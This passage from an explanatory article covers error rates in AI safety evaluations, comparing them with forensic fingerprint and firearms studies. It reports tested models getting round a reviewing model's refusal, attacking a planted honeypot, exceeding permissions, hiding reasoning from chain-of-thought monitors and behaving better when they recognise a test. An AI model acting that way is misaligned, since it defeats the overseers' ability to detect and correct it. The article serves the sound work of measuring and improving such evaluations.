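# Reporting error rates and uncertainty in published AI safety evaluations

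## What a safety test can get wrong

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for something that could make it dangerous to release or use. Like a medical screening test, it can flag a harmless model or pass a model that has the trait the evaluators were looking for. A test's error rates are how often it makes each of these mistakes. AI developers publish long reports on their evaluations, but they seldom state how often the tests behind a reassuring conclusion would have missed the danger.

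### What developers test and where they publish it

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. A misbehaviour test measures whether a model acts against its instructions or its developer's intent, for example by deceiving users or exceeding its permissions. A model may be able to do something harmful, such as breaking into a server, but never try to do it.

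Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical set of capability tests. Specialists in biology and chemical defence worked out catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then rated how much it had added, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists put the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist gave it 0. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, the model had to design DNA fragments that would evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, and it met all five grading criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens.

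Misbehaviour tests resemble traps. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), evaluators watch what the tested model does after a second model, which reviews risky commands, refuses one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Another test uses a honeypot, a bait that a well-behaved model should leave alone. OpenAI took very hard problems from a hacking benchmark, in which a model must capture a hidden "flag", and planted a second, easier flag in the system that runs the test. Sol made a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

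Both documents are system cards, in which a developer publishes test results for a new model. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports, each covering all its models. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on its own website and in Anthropic's system card, after Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text.

### Why so much rests on a negative finding

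*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design safer or simpler proxy tasks to stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to complete these tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release. If it fails, the developer treats it as safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this last step relies on the assumption, usually unstated, that a model which fails the proxy tasks cannot do the harmful acts.

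A negative finding is a published conclusion that a capability or behaviour is absent, rare or below a threshold. Recent system cards contain many. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its "CB-2" threshold, which means being able to stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. In November 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Sol "does not reach the High threshold" for AI self-improvement, while the larger GPT-6.2 Astra does (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

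A positive finding does not always stop a release. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, its most serious category. It later confirmed that the model had, and released it in September with stronger protections. In April Anthropic had gone further and kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model's capabilities had jumped. A negative finding allows a developer to do without such measures, but developers sometimes take them anyway. Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty" and still restricted access to the relevant biology capabilities.

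Such a finding is often a judgement based on many tests, with no single passing score. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decision on the same threshold in the following model's card, but asked what higher number would have changed it. Misbehaviour tests tend to produce a plain zero, which looks firmer. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases" and adds no qualification there. OpenAI is more careful in the system card, where it says that a zero on the honeypot test "does not establish" that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. It expanded its discussion of these limits six days after first publishing the card.

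### The four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose a model either has a property or lacks it, and a test either reports the property or does not. Four outcomes are possible.

| | The model has the property | The model lacks the property |
|---|---|---|
| The test reports the property | True positive | False positive (false alarm) |
| The test does not report it | False negative (miss) | True negative |

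The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of cases with the property that the test misses. Sensitivity is one minus that rate. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that the test wrongly flags, and specificity is one minus that rate. A test with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity therefore misses 15% of the models that have the property and wrongly flags 5% of those that lack it.

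When the table is applied to AI, a "case" can be a whole model or a single run of one, and the two have different miss rates. Misbehaviour comes in degrees, so evaluators must choose a cut-off, such as one violation in 1,000 runs, before they can sort models into the two columns. The table also has no cell for an inconclusive result, such as the one Anthropic reported from its test of automated influence campaigns.

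Any measured rate is an estimate from a limited number of trials. A 95% confidence interval shows the resulting uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate 95% of the time if the test were repeated many times. If a grader (the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a violation) flags 30 of 600 independent runs, the observed rate is 5% and the interval runs from about 3.5% to 7%. Smaller tests give wider intervals. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a biology test built on 21 unpublished experimental results. On a yes-or-no test with that many items, the interval around a score near 50% would extend roughly 20 percentage points either way.

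OpenAI already publishes intervals of this kind for some of its jailbreak tests, and Anthropic does so for some of its biology scores. But an ordinary confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the grader in the example misses half of all violations, the true rate is closer to 10%, which is outside the interval, and more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

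### Three quantities that readers confuse

Sol misbehaved in 55.4% of runs on the honeypot test, a rate specific to that test's conditions. OpenAI chose exceptionally hard problems and switched off the safeguards that ordinary users' requests pass through, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Sol attacks anything in normal use.

A test's miss rate is the share of misbehaving models that it fails to flag. Evaluators can measure it only by running the test on models they know to misbehave. Sol's result provides a little evidence about the honeypot test's miss rate, since it shows that the test detects the behaviour in at least one model that displays it openly.

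A regulator or a customer usually wants to know how likely a model that passed is to have the property anyway. This is the share of passing models that have the property. It depends on a factor outside the test, the base rate, which is how common the property was to begin with.

Counting makes the dependence plain. Take 1,000 models and a test with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | If 10% of models have the property | If 50% have it |
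|---|---|---|
| Models with the property | 100 | 500 |
| of which the test catches | 85 | 425 |
| of which the test misses | 15 | 75 |
| Models without the property | 900 | 500 |
| of which the test wrongly flags | 45 | 25 |
| of which the test passes | 855 | 475 |
| All models that pass | 870 | 550 |
| Share of passing models that have the property | 15 of 870, or 1.7% | 75 of 550, or 13.6% |

The test performs equally well in both columns, with a miss rate of 15%, but a model that passes is eight times as likely to be dangerous in the second. A reader who takes "the test misses 15%" to mean "a model that passed has a 15% chance of being dangerous" overestimates that chance by a factor of nearly nine in the first column and is roughly right in the second only by coincidence.

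In symbols, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the chance that a passing model has the property is

*b*(1 − *s*) / [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)*c*].

The same relation is easier to use with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the model has the property by (1 − *s*)/*c*, here 0.15/0.95, or about a sixth. A test that flags 5% of models whether or not they have the property is worthless despite its 95% specificity, because the multiplier is 0.95/0.95 = 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

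Nobody has 1,000 comparable frontier models from which to count a base rate, so the base rate for any one model is a judgement made before looking at the test result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows itself across all settings and has escaped notice. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, which serves as the base rate, and on the alignment assessment of the current models, which serves as the test result.

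The base rate for capabilities also tends to rise with each model generation. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first externally released model that OpenAI judged to have reached its High threshold for self-improvement, and its successors have a much higher prior chance of reaching that threshold than its predecessors did. Even if the test remains equally sensitive, a pass gives less assurance about a newer model than it did about a model a few generations earlier.

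### Six hundred runs and no flags

The calculations from here on use an invented test. A developer wants to know whether a new model exceeds its permissions. The developer's evaluators write 60 scenarios, each an ordinary office task with a shortcut through files or accounts that the model has no authority to use. Because a model can act differently each time it is given the same task, they run every scenario 10 times. A grader, itself a language model, checks the records of all 600 runs for use of the shortcut and flags none.

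The observed rate of misbehaviour in the 600 runs is zero. How reassuring this is depends on the test's sensitivity, which the evaluators have not measured. If sensitivity is 85%, with specificity at 95% and a base rate of one half, the earlier table applies and the model still has a 13.6% chance of having the property. If sensitivity is 50% and the other values are unchanged, the chance is 34.5% (250 of the 725 models that pass). The developer cannot tell from the 600 runs alone which figure applies. A model that exceeds its permissions could pass this test for any of three reasons.

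A behaviour may be too rare to appear in a test's runs. In OpenAI's test with the refused command, Sol exploited gaps in the reviewing system in 0.3% of cases. A model that took a forbidden shortcut at that rate would have about a 16% chance of completing 600 independent runs without doing so once (0.997^600). At one violation per 1,000 runs, that chance rises to 55%. OpenAI's tests of Astra in simulated workplaces may include a small example of this problem. Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs without instructions about asking for confirmation, and in 0.3% of runs with them. The instructions are meant to make the model more careful, so the difference is more likely due to chance than to harm done by the instructions. A reader who saw only the first set of runs would have concluded that the behaviour was absent.

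The grader may miss a violation that did occur. For example, Anthropic says the automatic scoring in its DNA test can reject approaches that might work, though it can also pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus. A less obvious problem arises when the grader relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI judged misbehaviour this way when it simulated its own engineers using Astra, and it counted about 53% fewer serious flags than for Sol. The same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, a finding that comes largely from tests in which evaluators told the model to evade monitoring. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect reasoning that reveals less. Most of it may well reflect better behaviour, as OpenAI believes, but we can't determine how much from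 the flag count alone.

A test can also miss a property because its conditions never bring it out. Tests of capabilities depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to get the most out of a model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in its first published test. The same model exploited 71%, on a single attempt, after other researchers gave it better tools. In tests for misbehaviour, the scenario may not give the model a reason to misbehave, or the model may recognise that it is probably being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

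Evaluators can check at least part of this. When OpenAI set up a simulated message board full of improper instructions, it recorded how often each model found the board (at least 97.5% of the time) as well as how often it obeyed. Astra's obedience rate of zero therefore can't be explained by its never having found the board. The invented test should also record how often the model came across the forbidden shortcut. If that happened in only 200 of the 600 runs, the developer has only 200 observations of how the model responds to the shortcut.

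## How forensic science measured its examiners' errors

For about a century, fingerprint examiners were in much the same position as the developer with 600 clean runs. They knew of hardly any mistakes, but nobody had measured how many went unnoticed. In 1984 the US Department of Justice described fingerprinting as infallible. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau's error rate was one in 11 million, because it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of a single mistake. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) explained that this reasoning is fallacious because it assumes that every error came to light. Judicature's *Up to the Courts* describes a cruder version of the argument, in which an expert witness put his error rate at zero because every case in which he had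 testified had ended in a conviction.

### The Mayfield error

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 193 people. An FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. The Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, but the FBI arrested Mayfield in May. He had no connection with the attack, and the FBI later apologised. Reviewers blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias. The first examiner had marked seven features on the Madrid print, then reinterpreted five to agree better with Mayfield's.

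The FBI then asked an internal committee to examine the scientific basis of fingerprint comparison. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, describes the committee's work in *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022). In 2006 the committee recommended black-box studies, in which researchers give examiners cases with known answers and count the errors without asking how the examiners decide. In 2009 the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, concluded that much forensic evidence reached criminal trials without any meaningful validation or measurement of error rates.

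### The design of the 2011 fingerprint study

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large black-box study of fingerprint examiners. The researchers, from the FBI and the nonprofit research organisation Noblis, used latent prints, which are the partial, often smudged marks that fingers leave on objects, and exemplars, which are cleaner prints taken from known people. They had collected the prints under controlled conditions, so they knew which ones came from the same finger.

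The researchers combined 356 latent fingerprints and 484 exemplar prints into 744 pairs, of which 520 matched and 224 did not. Because random non-matching pairs would have been too easy, they built these pairs from difficult look-alikes found by searching an FBI database of prints from more than 58 million people.

Each of 169 examiners received about 100 pairs. The software showed the latent first, and the examiner decided whether it was good enough to use. If so, the exemplar appeared, and the examiner chose identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) or inconclusive. Examiners had several weeks but could not return to an earlier pair. Some latents had no match in the set, so examiners could not find the answers by elimination. The examiners did not know the true answers, and the researchers did not know which examiner had given which response.

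The examiners declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 450 matching pairs, a false negative rate of 7.5%. Five examiners made all the false positives, while 85% of examiners made at least one false negative. Yet 65% of the participants said they were unaware of having made a wrong exclusion since their training. In casework, examiners seldom learn that a suspect they excluded had left the print, so most of them had learned little about their own false negative rate from long experience.

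The misses were concentrated in certain pairs, some of which misled almost everybody. For example, 15 of 18 examiners excluded one matching pair with a badly distorted exemplar. A second opinion therefore catches fewer mistakes than it would if examiners' errors were independent. Examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the matching pairs they saw, including those with unusable latents. With independent errors, two examiners would both exclude the same matching pair 5.3% × 5.3%, or about 0.3%, of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 0.85%, about three times as high. A second examiner would still have caught most of the misses.

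The two rates are also easy to misread. The 7.5% is the share of matching pairs that examiners excluded, but the National Institute of Justice describes it as the share of exclusions that were wrong. That share depends on how many of the pairs match, just as the probability that a model is dangerous despite passing an evaluation depends on how common dangerous models are. In this study, 59% of the comparisons involved matching prints, and 11% of exclusions were wrong.

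### What PCAST asked for

President Obama asked PCAST in 2015 what else scientists could do to strengthen forensic evidence. Its 2016 report argued that when a method depends on an examiner's judgement, only black-box studies can establish its validity. PCAST wanted several such studies, run by separate groups with no stake in the outcome. It said the samples should resemble real evidence, and neither the examiners nor anyone interacting with them should know the correct answers. It also wanted researchers to fix their analysis in advance and release their data.

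PCAST also wanted juries to hear an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. If examiners make no false positives in 100 independent tests, reporting a rate of 0% would be misleading, because the 95% upper bound is 3%. After 10 tests without an error, the bound is 26%.

It then applied the rule to the two fingerprint studies it considered properly designed, counting only comparisons in which the examiner reached a conclusion. The 2011 study had 6 errors in 3,628 comparisons, or 1 in 604, with an upper bound of 1 in 306. The Miami-Dade police study, completed in 2014, had 42 errors in 995 comparisons, or 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. The higher error rate is surprising because the Miami-Dade researchers had not picked look-alikes from a large database, which should have made their non-matching pairs easier to tell apart.

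In 35 of the 42 cases, the participant seemed to have recorded the wrong answer by accident, though the researchers could not be certain. Leaving those cases out lowers the upper bound to 1 in 73, but accidents like these can also lead to wrongful convictions. PCAST reported the lower figure but objected to using it, because researchers who discard errors after seeing the results can make almost any method look good.

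PCAST was less careful in setting the largest acceptable error rate. It treated a method as scientifically unreliable if examiners falsely declared a match in more than about 1 in 20 comparisons. *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017) criticises PCAST for not really explaining where that limit came from.

The Justice Department announced that it would not follow PCAST's recommendations. In a later statement, it rejected the claim that only black-box studies can establish validity, but it did not produce rival data. When PCAST invited interested parties to submit well-designed studies it had overlooked, the department concluded that it had none to add.

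### Error rates for bullets and cartridge cases

PCAST found only one properly designed study of firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case. Baldwin and colleagues ran it in 2014 at the Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Iowa. PCAST wanted independent confirmation of the results. The FBI and Ames then ran a larger study. *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022) describes how it was set up, and *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports the error rates.

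The examiners received packets of 30 comparisons by post. For each comparison, they examined one questioned bullet or cartridge case alongside two that the researchers had fired from a single gun. About a third of the comparisons were true matches, but the proportion varied from packet to packet so that the examiners couldn't guess it. The FBI bought pistols with barrels and slides made one after another on the same tools, because such parts leave very similar marks. It also used steel cartridge cases, which take fainter marks than brass.

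| Study | Items compared | Examiners | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulery and colleagues | Fingerprints | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Baldwin and colleagues | Cartridge cases | 218 | 0.94% | 0.37% |
| Chumbley and colleagues | Cartridge cases | 173 | 0.93% (0.55% to 1.57%) | 1.87% (1.16% to 2.99%) |
| Chumbley and colleagues | Bullets | 173 | 0.66% (0.31% to 1.42%) | 2.87% (1.89% to 4.26%) |

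The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. All the rates count an inconclusive answer as a comparison without an error, a practice critics dispute.

The miss rate for cartridge cases was five times as high in the second firearms study as in the first. The choice of gun may explain much of the difference. Baldwin and colleagues had used Ruger pistols, which scrape a distinctive extra mark onto the cartridge case as they eject it. The FBI researchers chose other pistols for their cartridge cases so that examiners would not have this clue. A miss rate therefore depends on the material examined as well as the method, and can change several-fold when the material changes.

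Error rates also varied between examiners. Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false positives on bullets, and 139 made no errors of either kind on them. Several answers from one examiner contain less information about the profession than the same number from different examiners, so Chumbley and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, which gives each examiner a separate error rate and estimates how widely those rates vary. The interval for the false positive rate on bullets is 0.3% to 1.4% under this model, compared with 0.4% to 1.1% under a standard calculation that treats all comparisons as alike.

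An individual examiner's clean record is weak evidence of a low error rate when it covers few comparisons. In the 2011 fingerprint study, each examiner saw about 33 non-matching pairs, and an examiner with no false positives in 33 independent comparisons could still have a true false-positive rate of nearly 9%. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, reanalysed that study with a method that combines an examiner's own answers with those of the whole group. This gives an estimated risk of error even for an examiner with no recorded errors.

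### Who took part and what they examined

Confidence intervals don't correct for an unrepresentative sample of examiners. In *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2023), the statisticians Khan and Carriquiry argue that no existing study supports a claim about the error rate of a whole profession. They found that every black-box study they knew of had used volunteers. In the 2011 study, most participants were volunteers, though employers had encouraged or required some to take part.

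The FBI and Ames study was more selective, accepting only members of the main professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories in the United States. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts in a database of court materials. About 63% were current members of the association and 65% had a public employer, but only 38% met both conditions. These percentages are rough, because the 60 were not a random sample and came disproportionately from federal courts, but they show that people outside the study's pool testify in court. Some of those people work in laboratories with less quality control.

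Many volunteers then failed to return any answers. In the firearms study, 256 examiners remained after the researchers excluded FBI staff. Of these, 173 returned results and 79 finished all six packets. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that the active participants left about 35% of their assigned comparisons unanswered across the whole study. In the fingerprint study, a third of those who enrolled returned no answers, but the rest answered almost everything.

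Missing answers do little harm if examiners skip comparisons at random, but they bias the result if examiners skip the ones they would have got wrong. Khan and Carriquiry looked for signs of this in a 2021 palm print study by Eldridge, De Donno and Champod, which had linked four examiner traits to more errors. Examiners employed outside the United States made up 19% of the group but 29% of those who left more than half their items blank, a difference that would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories also skipped more, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The other two traits showed no such pattern.

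Khan and Carriquiry themselves call this evidence weak, and neither result would survive a standard correction for testing four traits at once. They also observe that examiners answered more items they rated very easy (910) than very difficult (545). The study may just have contained more easy items, but nobody else can check because the palm-print researchers declined to release details of the unanswered comparisons.

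Khan and Carriquiry simulated a study like the firearms one to show how much skipped comparisons could distort the error rate. The simulation had 173 examiners with 20 comparisons each, and about 18% of the answers were missing. Ten examiners had a 55% to 60% chance of error on each comparison, while the others almost never erred. When examiners skipped 87% of the comparisons they would have got wrong, the observed false positive rate was 0.7%, the same as the raw rate for bullets in the real study. With all answers included, the rate was 3.6%, about five times as high.

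This shows that the published summary was compatible with a much higher error rate, though Khan and Carriquiry emphasise that it is not an estimate of the real rate. The FBI later released some of the data. Unlike in the simulation, every false positive came from an examiner who had answered every comparison in the accuracy round. The other examiners each left exactly half their comparisons unanswered, which looks more like failing to return one of two packets than like avoiding hard items, though it would still help to know who they were.

 

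Monson and colleagues had answered the complaint about volunteers in advance, noting that US law requires informed consent from research subjects, so any study of working examiners must rely on people who agree to take part. But researchers can meet that requirement without letting participants nominate themselves. Khan and Carriquiry suggest inviting people chosen at random from membership lists, which would at least show how many refuse. Monson and colleagues also point out that the average participant completed more than 100 comparisons despite the dropouts. Having that many comparisons makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce bias.

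Defenders of the studies argue that examiners make fewer errors in real casework than the published rates imply. Chumbley and colleagues say that their rates may be an upper bound for casework because they chose unusually difficult specimens. Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, adds that the studies left out verification, in which a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. He also argues that the studies measured individual analysts rather than the method.

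Verification by a second examiner probably reduces errors. No two examiners in the 2011 study made the same false positive, and when second examiners in Miami-Dade rechecked 15 of the 42 false positives, they repeated none. The Justice Department wanted to multiply the two examiners' error rates together, but PCAST rejected this because a difficult print can mislead both. In many laboratories, the second examiner also knows what the first concluded.

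Using difficult specimens doesn't guarantee that a study's error rate is an upper bound for real cases either. Participants knew they were in a study, and Monson and colleagues accept that this could have made them more or less careful than usual. Real cases can also expose examiners to biasing information about a suspect, as PCAST notes. These influences can make the measured error rate higher or lower than the rate in real cases, and nobody has measured their combined effect.

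*Data Simulation for Firearms Validity Studies* separates flaws that damage the data from flaws in how researchers summarise them. The second kind is easier to repair. If the raw answers are available, another statistician can recalculate the intervals or count inconclusive answers differently, but reanalysis cannot supply data from examiners who never took part.

### Error rates in court

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court listed five factors that a judge may consider before admitting scientific testimony, including the method's "known or potential" error rate. Courts began citing the 2011 fingerprint study almost as soon as it appeared. In the trial of Donny Love for bombing a federal courthouse in San Diego, the judge refused to exclude fingerprint evidence and cited the study's six false positives in 4,083 comparisons.

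According to Khan and Carriquiry, judges who consider an error rate nearly always find it low enough to admit the evidence. *United States v. Shipp* (2019) was an exception. The court noted that a firearms examiner might wrongly declare a match once in 46 examinations, and allowed the examiner to say only that the marks were consistent with the defendant's gun. The 1 in 46 figure was PCAST's upper bound for the 2014 Ames study; PCAST's estimate was 1 in 66.

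The *Shipp* court also compared this figure with the error rate for DNA analysis, which it put as low as 1 in 10 billion. The comparison is unfair to firearms examiners because the DNA figure covers only the chance that two people share a profile, while the error rate from a black-box study also includes human mistakes. DNA laboratories can mix up or contaminate samples, and PCAST says such failures are far more common than coincidental matches.

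In *Abruquah v. Maryland* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland examined the firearms studies in detail, including their treatment of inconclusive answers. It held, by four votes to three, that the trial judge should not have let an examiner testify without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The court found that the studies could support testimony only that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun.

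### What carries over to AI tests

The 600 runs of the invented test are like casework, because nobody knows which of them, if any, contain a violation. A developer who treats the absence of flags as proof of accuracy repeats the reasoning behind the one-in-11-million figure. To learn the test's miss rate, the developer needs cases known to contain the behaviour, like the 520 matching pairs.

The caution that Chumbley and colleagues applied to their examiners also applies to the 600 runs. The runs come from 60 scenarios, and a model may respond similarly each time it is given the same one. If all ten runs of each scenario had the same outcome, the developer would have 60 independent observations. The effective number is between 60 and 600, depending on how much the runs of each scenario vary.

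PCAST's rule against changing the analysis afterwards applies almost unchanged to AI safety evaluations. If the grader had flagged five runs and the evaluators had dismissed them as software faults, the evaluators might be right, as the Miami-Dade researchers might have been, but readers should see the result with and without those runs.

The priorities of forensic science are the reverse of what a safety test needs. Courts worry most about convicting an innocent person, so they concentrate on false positives. In *United States v. Mitchell* (2004), a federal appeals court called the rate of false negatives "immaterial" when prosecutors use a fingerprint to prove a match. A false negative is the more dangerous error for a developer who reports that a dangerous behaviour is absent. The closest forensic equivalent of such a report is an exclusion, and many laboratories do not routinely verify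 exclusions. The relevant figure from the fingerprint study for AI tests is therefore the 7.5% false negative rate, rather than the 0.1% false positive rate.

Human examiners also change slowly, so when researchers retested 75 of the same people seven months after the 2011 study, they could expect the results to be informative about the original group. AI developers often replace a model within months, and a miss rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor, particularly if the new model hides its reasoning better or the developer has changed the grader.

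Finally, a model can behave differently when it is tested, whereas a smudged fingerprint that misleads an examiner is the same in a study as in a criminal case. If a model recognises the test and behaves well only there, a miss rate measured on models that misbehave openly will be too low for the models that evaluators most need to catch.

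## Counting inconclusive, refused and missing results

Firearms examiners' low error rates depend partly on how researchers count inconclusive answers. The FBI and Ames study covered 8,640 comparisons (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*). *A call for open science in forensics* points out that well over 40% of the answers were inconclusive. AI evaluators have a similar problem when a model refuses a task, a run crashes or a result is too ambiguous to classify. How they count these cases can change the reported error rate several-fold, so they should set the counting rule before they see any results and publish that rule.

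### Three ways to count the same answers

When examiners judge a set of pairs that come from different sources, they wrongly call *d* of them a match, correctly exclude *f* and call *e* inconclusive. Researchers have calculated the false positive rate in three ways.

| Inconclusive answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Left out | *d* / (*d* + *f*) |
| Counted as correct | *d* / (*d* + *e* + *f*) |
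| Counted as errors | (*d* + *e*) / (*d* + *e* + *f*) |

The false negative rate works the same way for pairs from the same source. PCAST left inconclusive answers out of the total. The fingerprint and firearms studies included them but didn't count them as errors, so critics say the studies counted them as correct.

In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) tested 228 examiners from crime laboratories across the United States. Each examiner received eight comparisons by post, and the number of true matches varied at random between three and five. In each comparison, the examiner compared one questioned cartridge case with three from a single gun. The guns were pistols that had been in ordinary use, half Berettas and half HiPoints. The analysis covers 1,811 comparisons.

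| | Identification | Elimination | Inconclusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 851 | 1 | 59 | 911 |
| Different guns | 5 | 572 | 323 | 900 |

When examiners reached a conclusion, they were right about 99.9% of the same-gun pairs and 99.1% of the different-gun pairs. Of all the pairs they examined, they correctly identified 93.4% of the same-gun pairs and 63.5% of the different-gun pairs. (Guyll and colleagues estimated these rates by resampling the data, so the last digit can differ from what you get by dividing the counts.) The error rates come from the same counts.

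| Inconclusive answers | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1 of 852 (0.1%) | 5 of 577 (0.9%) |
| Counted as correct | 1 of 911 (0.1%) | 5 of 900 (0.6%) |
| Counted as errors | 60 of 911 (6.6%) | 328 of 900 (36.4%) |

The first two methods give similar error rates, and neither shows that examiners failed to rule out more than a third of the guns that had not fired the questioned case. Sensitivity equals one minus the false negative rate only if a test has two possible outcomes. With a third outcome, a test can have low error rates and still detect little. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of a method that returns "inconclusive" every time, which is useless even though its false positive and false negative rates are both 0%.

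### Why different-gun pairs drew more inconclusive answers

Examiners called 35.9% of the different-gun pairs inconclusive, but only 6.5% of the same-gun pairs. Part of the reason is that disagreement between two cartridge cases is harder to interpret than agreement. Examiners assume that every gun leaves unique marks, so enough agreement justifies an identification. But wear, debris, different ammunition or deliberate alteration could make one gun leave two different sets of marks.

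Some laboratories go further and forbid examiners to eliminate a gun based on differences in these fine marks, however large. This may be why 18% of the examiners in the study never eliminated a gun. They identified every same-gun pair and called every different-gun pair inconclusive, so their "inconclusive" effectively meant "different gun".

The FBI and Ames study had a similar group. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) separated out the examiners who never eliminated a gun on its individual marks. These examiners' false positive rate on bullets was 0.4% with inconclusive answers counted as correct and 100% with them left out, because the group had no correct eliminations and only its few false matches remained in the calculation.

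An inconclusive answer can therefore be informative. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, it multiplied the odds that the cartridge cases came from different guns by about 5.6. The factor was about 56 for HiPoints, because examiners almost never called a same-gun HiPoint pair inconclusive, and 3.2 for Berettas. A juror who takes "inconclusive" to mean "no information" will overlook evidence in favour of an innocent suspect, whose gun is unlikely to have fired the questioned case.

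Fingerprint examiners show the opposite pattern. In Luby and Kadane's count, which includes prints that examiners judged unusable, examiners were 2.2 times as likely to give no conclusion on a same-finger pair as on a different-finger pair. The ratio for bullets was 0.33. An inconclusive result is therefore evidence for a match in fingerprint comparisons but against one in bullet comparisons.

### The dispute over inconclusive answers

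Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that an inconclusive answer is an error when the examiner had enough information to decide. They propose using a panel of independent experts, or the consensus of a study's participants, to determine whether there was enough.

*How to make better forensic decisions* gives a statistical reason for concern about inconclusive answers. An examiner who may answer "inconclusive" uses two cut-offs on a scale of similarity, declaring a match above the higher one and an exclusion below the lower one. The hardest cases fall in between, so examiners can reduce their errors by moving the cut-offs further apart, without getting any better at telling matches from non-matches.

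Many examiners regard "inconclusive" as a proper answer, and their professional association's standard scale includes it. Crime-scene marks are often partial or degraded, and forcing examiners to decide would produce more false matches and false exclusions. Critics of the panel idea add that experts can agree on the wrong answer. In the 2011 fingerprint study, a majority vote would have endorsed the wrong exclusion of the badly distorted print.

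Swofford and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) think the two sides are arguing about different things. Method conformance is whether an examiner followed the procedure. An examiner acts inappropriately by answering "inconclusive" when the procedure's criteria require an identification, or by declaring a match when the criteria aren't met, even if the match is real. Method performance is how well the answers distinguish matching pairs from non-matching ones, which researchers can measure only if they know which pairs truly match. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the source, so on this view the answer can be inappropriate but never incorrect.

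They conclude that two error rates cannot describe a method with three possible answers, and that researchers should publish the full table of outcomes. In their example, two invented methods each have 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. The first gives inconclusive answers for 10% of matching pairs and 40% of non-matching pairs, and the second gives them for 40% of matching pairs and 10% of non-matching pairs. A reader who saw only the error rates could not tell whether an inconclusive answer made a match more or less likely.

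Their distinction settles what to publish, but it doesn't tell a court or a laboratory how many of the inconclusive answers better examiners would have avoided. Luby and Kadane try to estimate this from the pattern of answers. Imagine eight examiners who each judge the same four items, with a quarter of all answers inconclusive. If two examiners called everything inconclusive and the other six always decided, the cause would seem to be the examiners. If all eight were stumped by the same item, the cause would seem to be the item. Luby and Kadane measure how much the inconclusive rate varies between examiners and how much it varies between items, and attribute to the examiners the share

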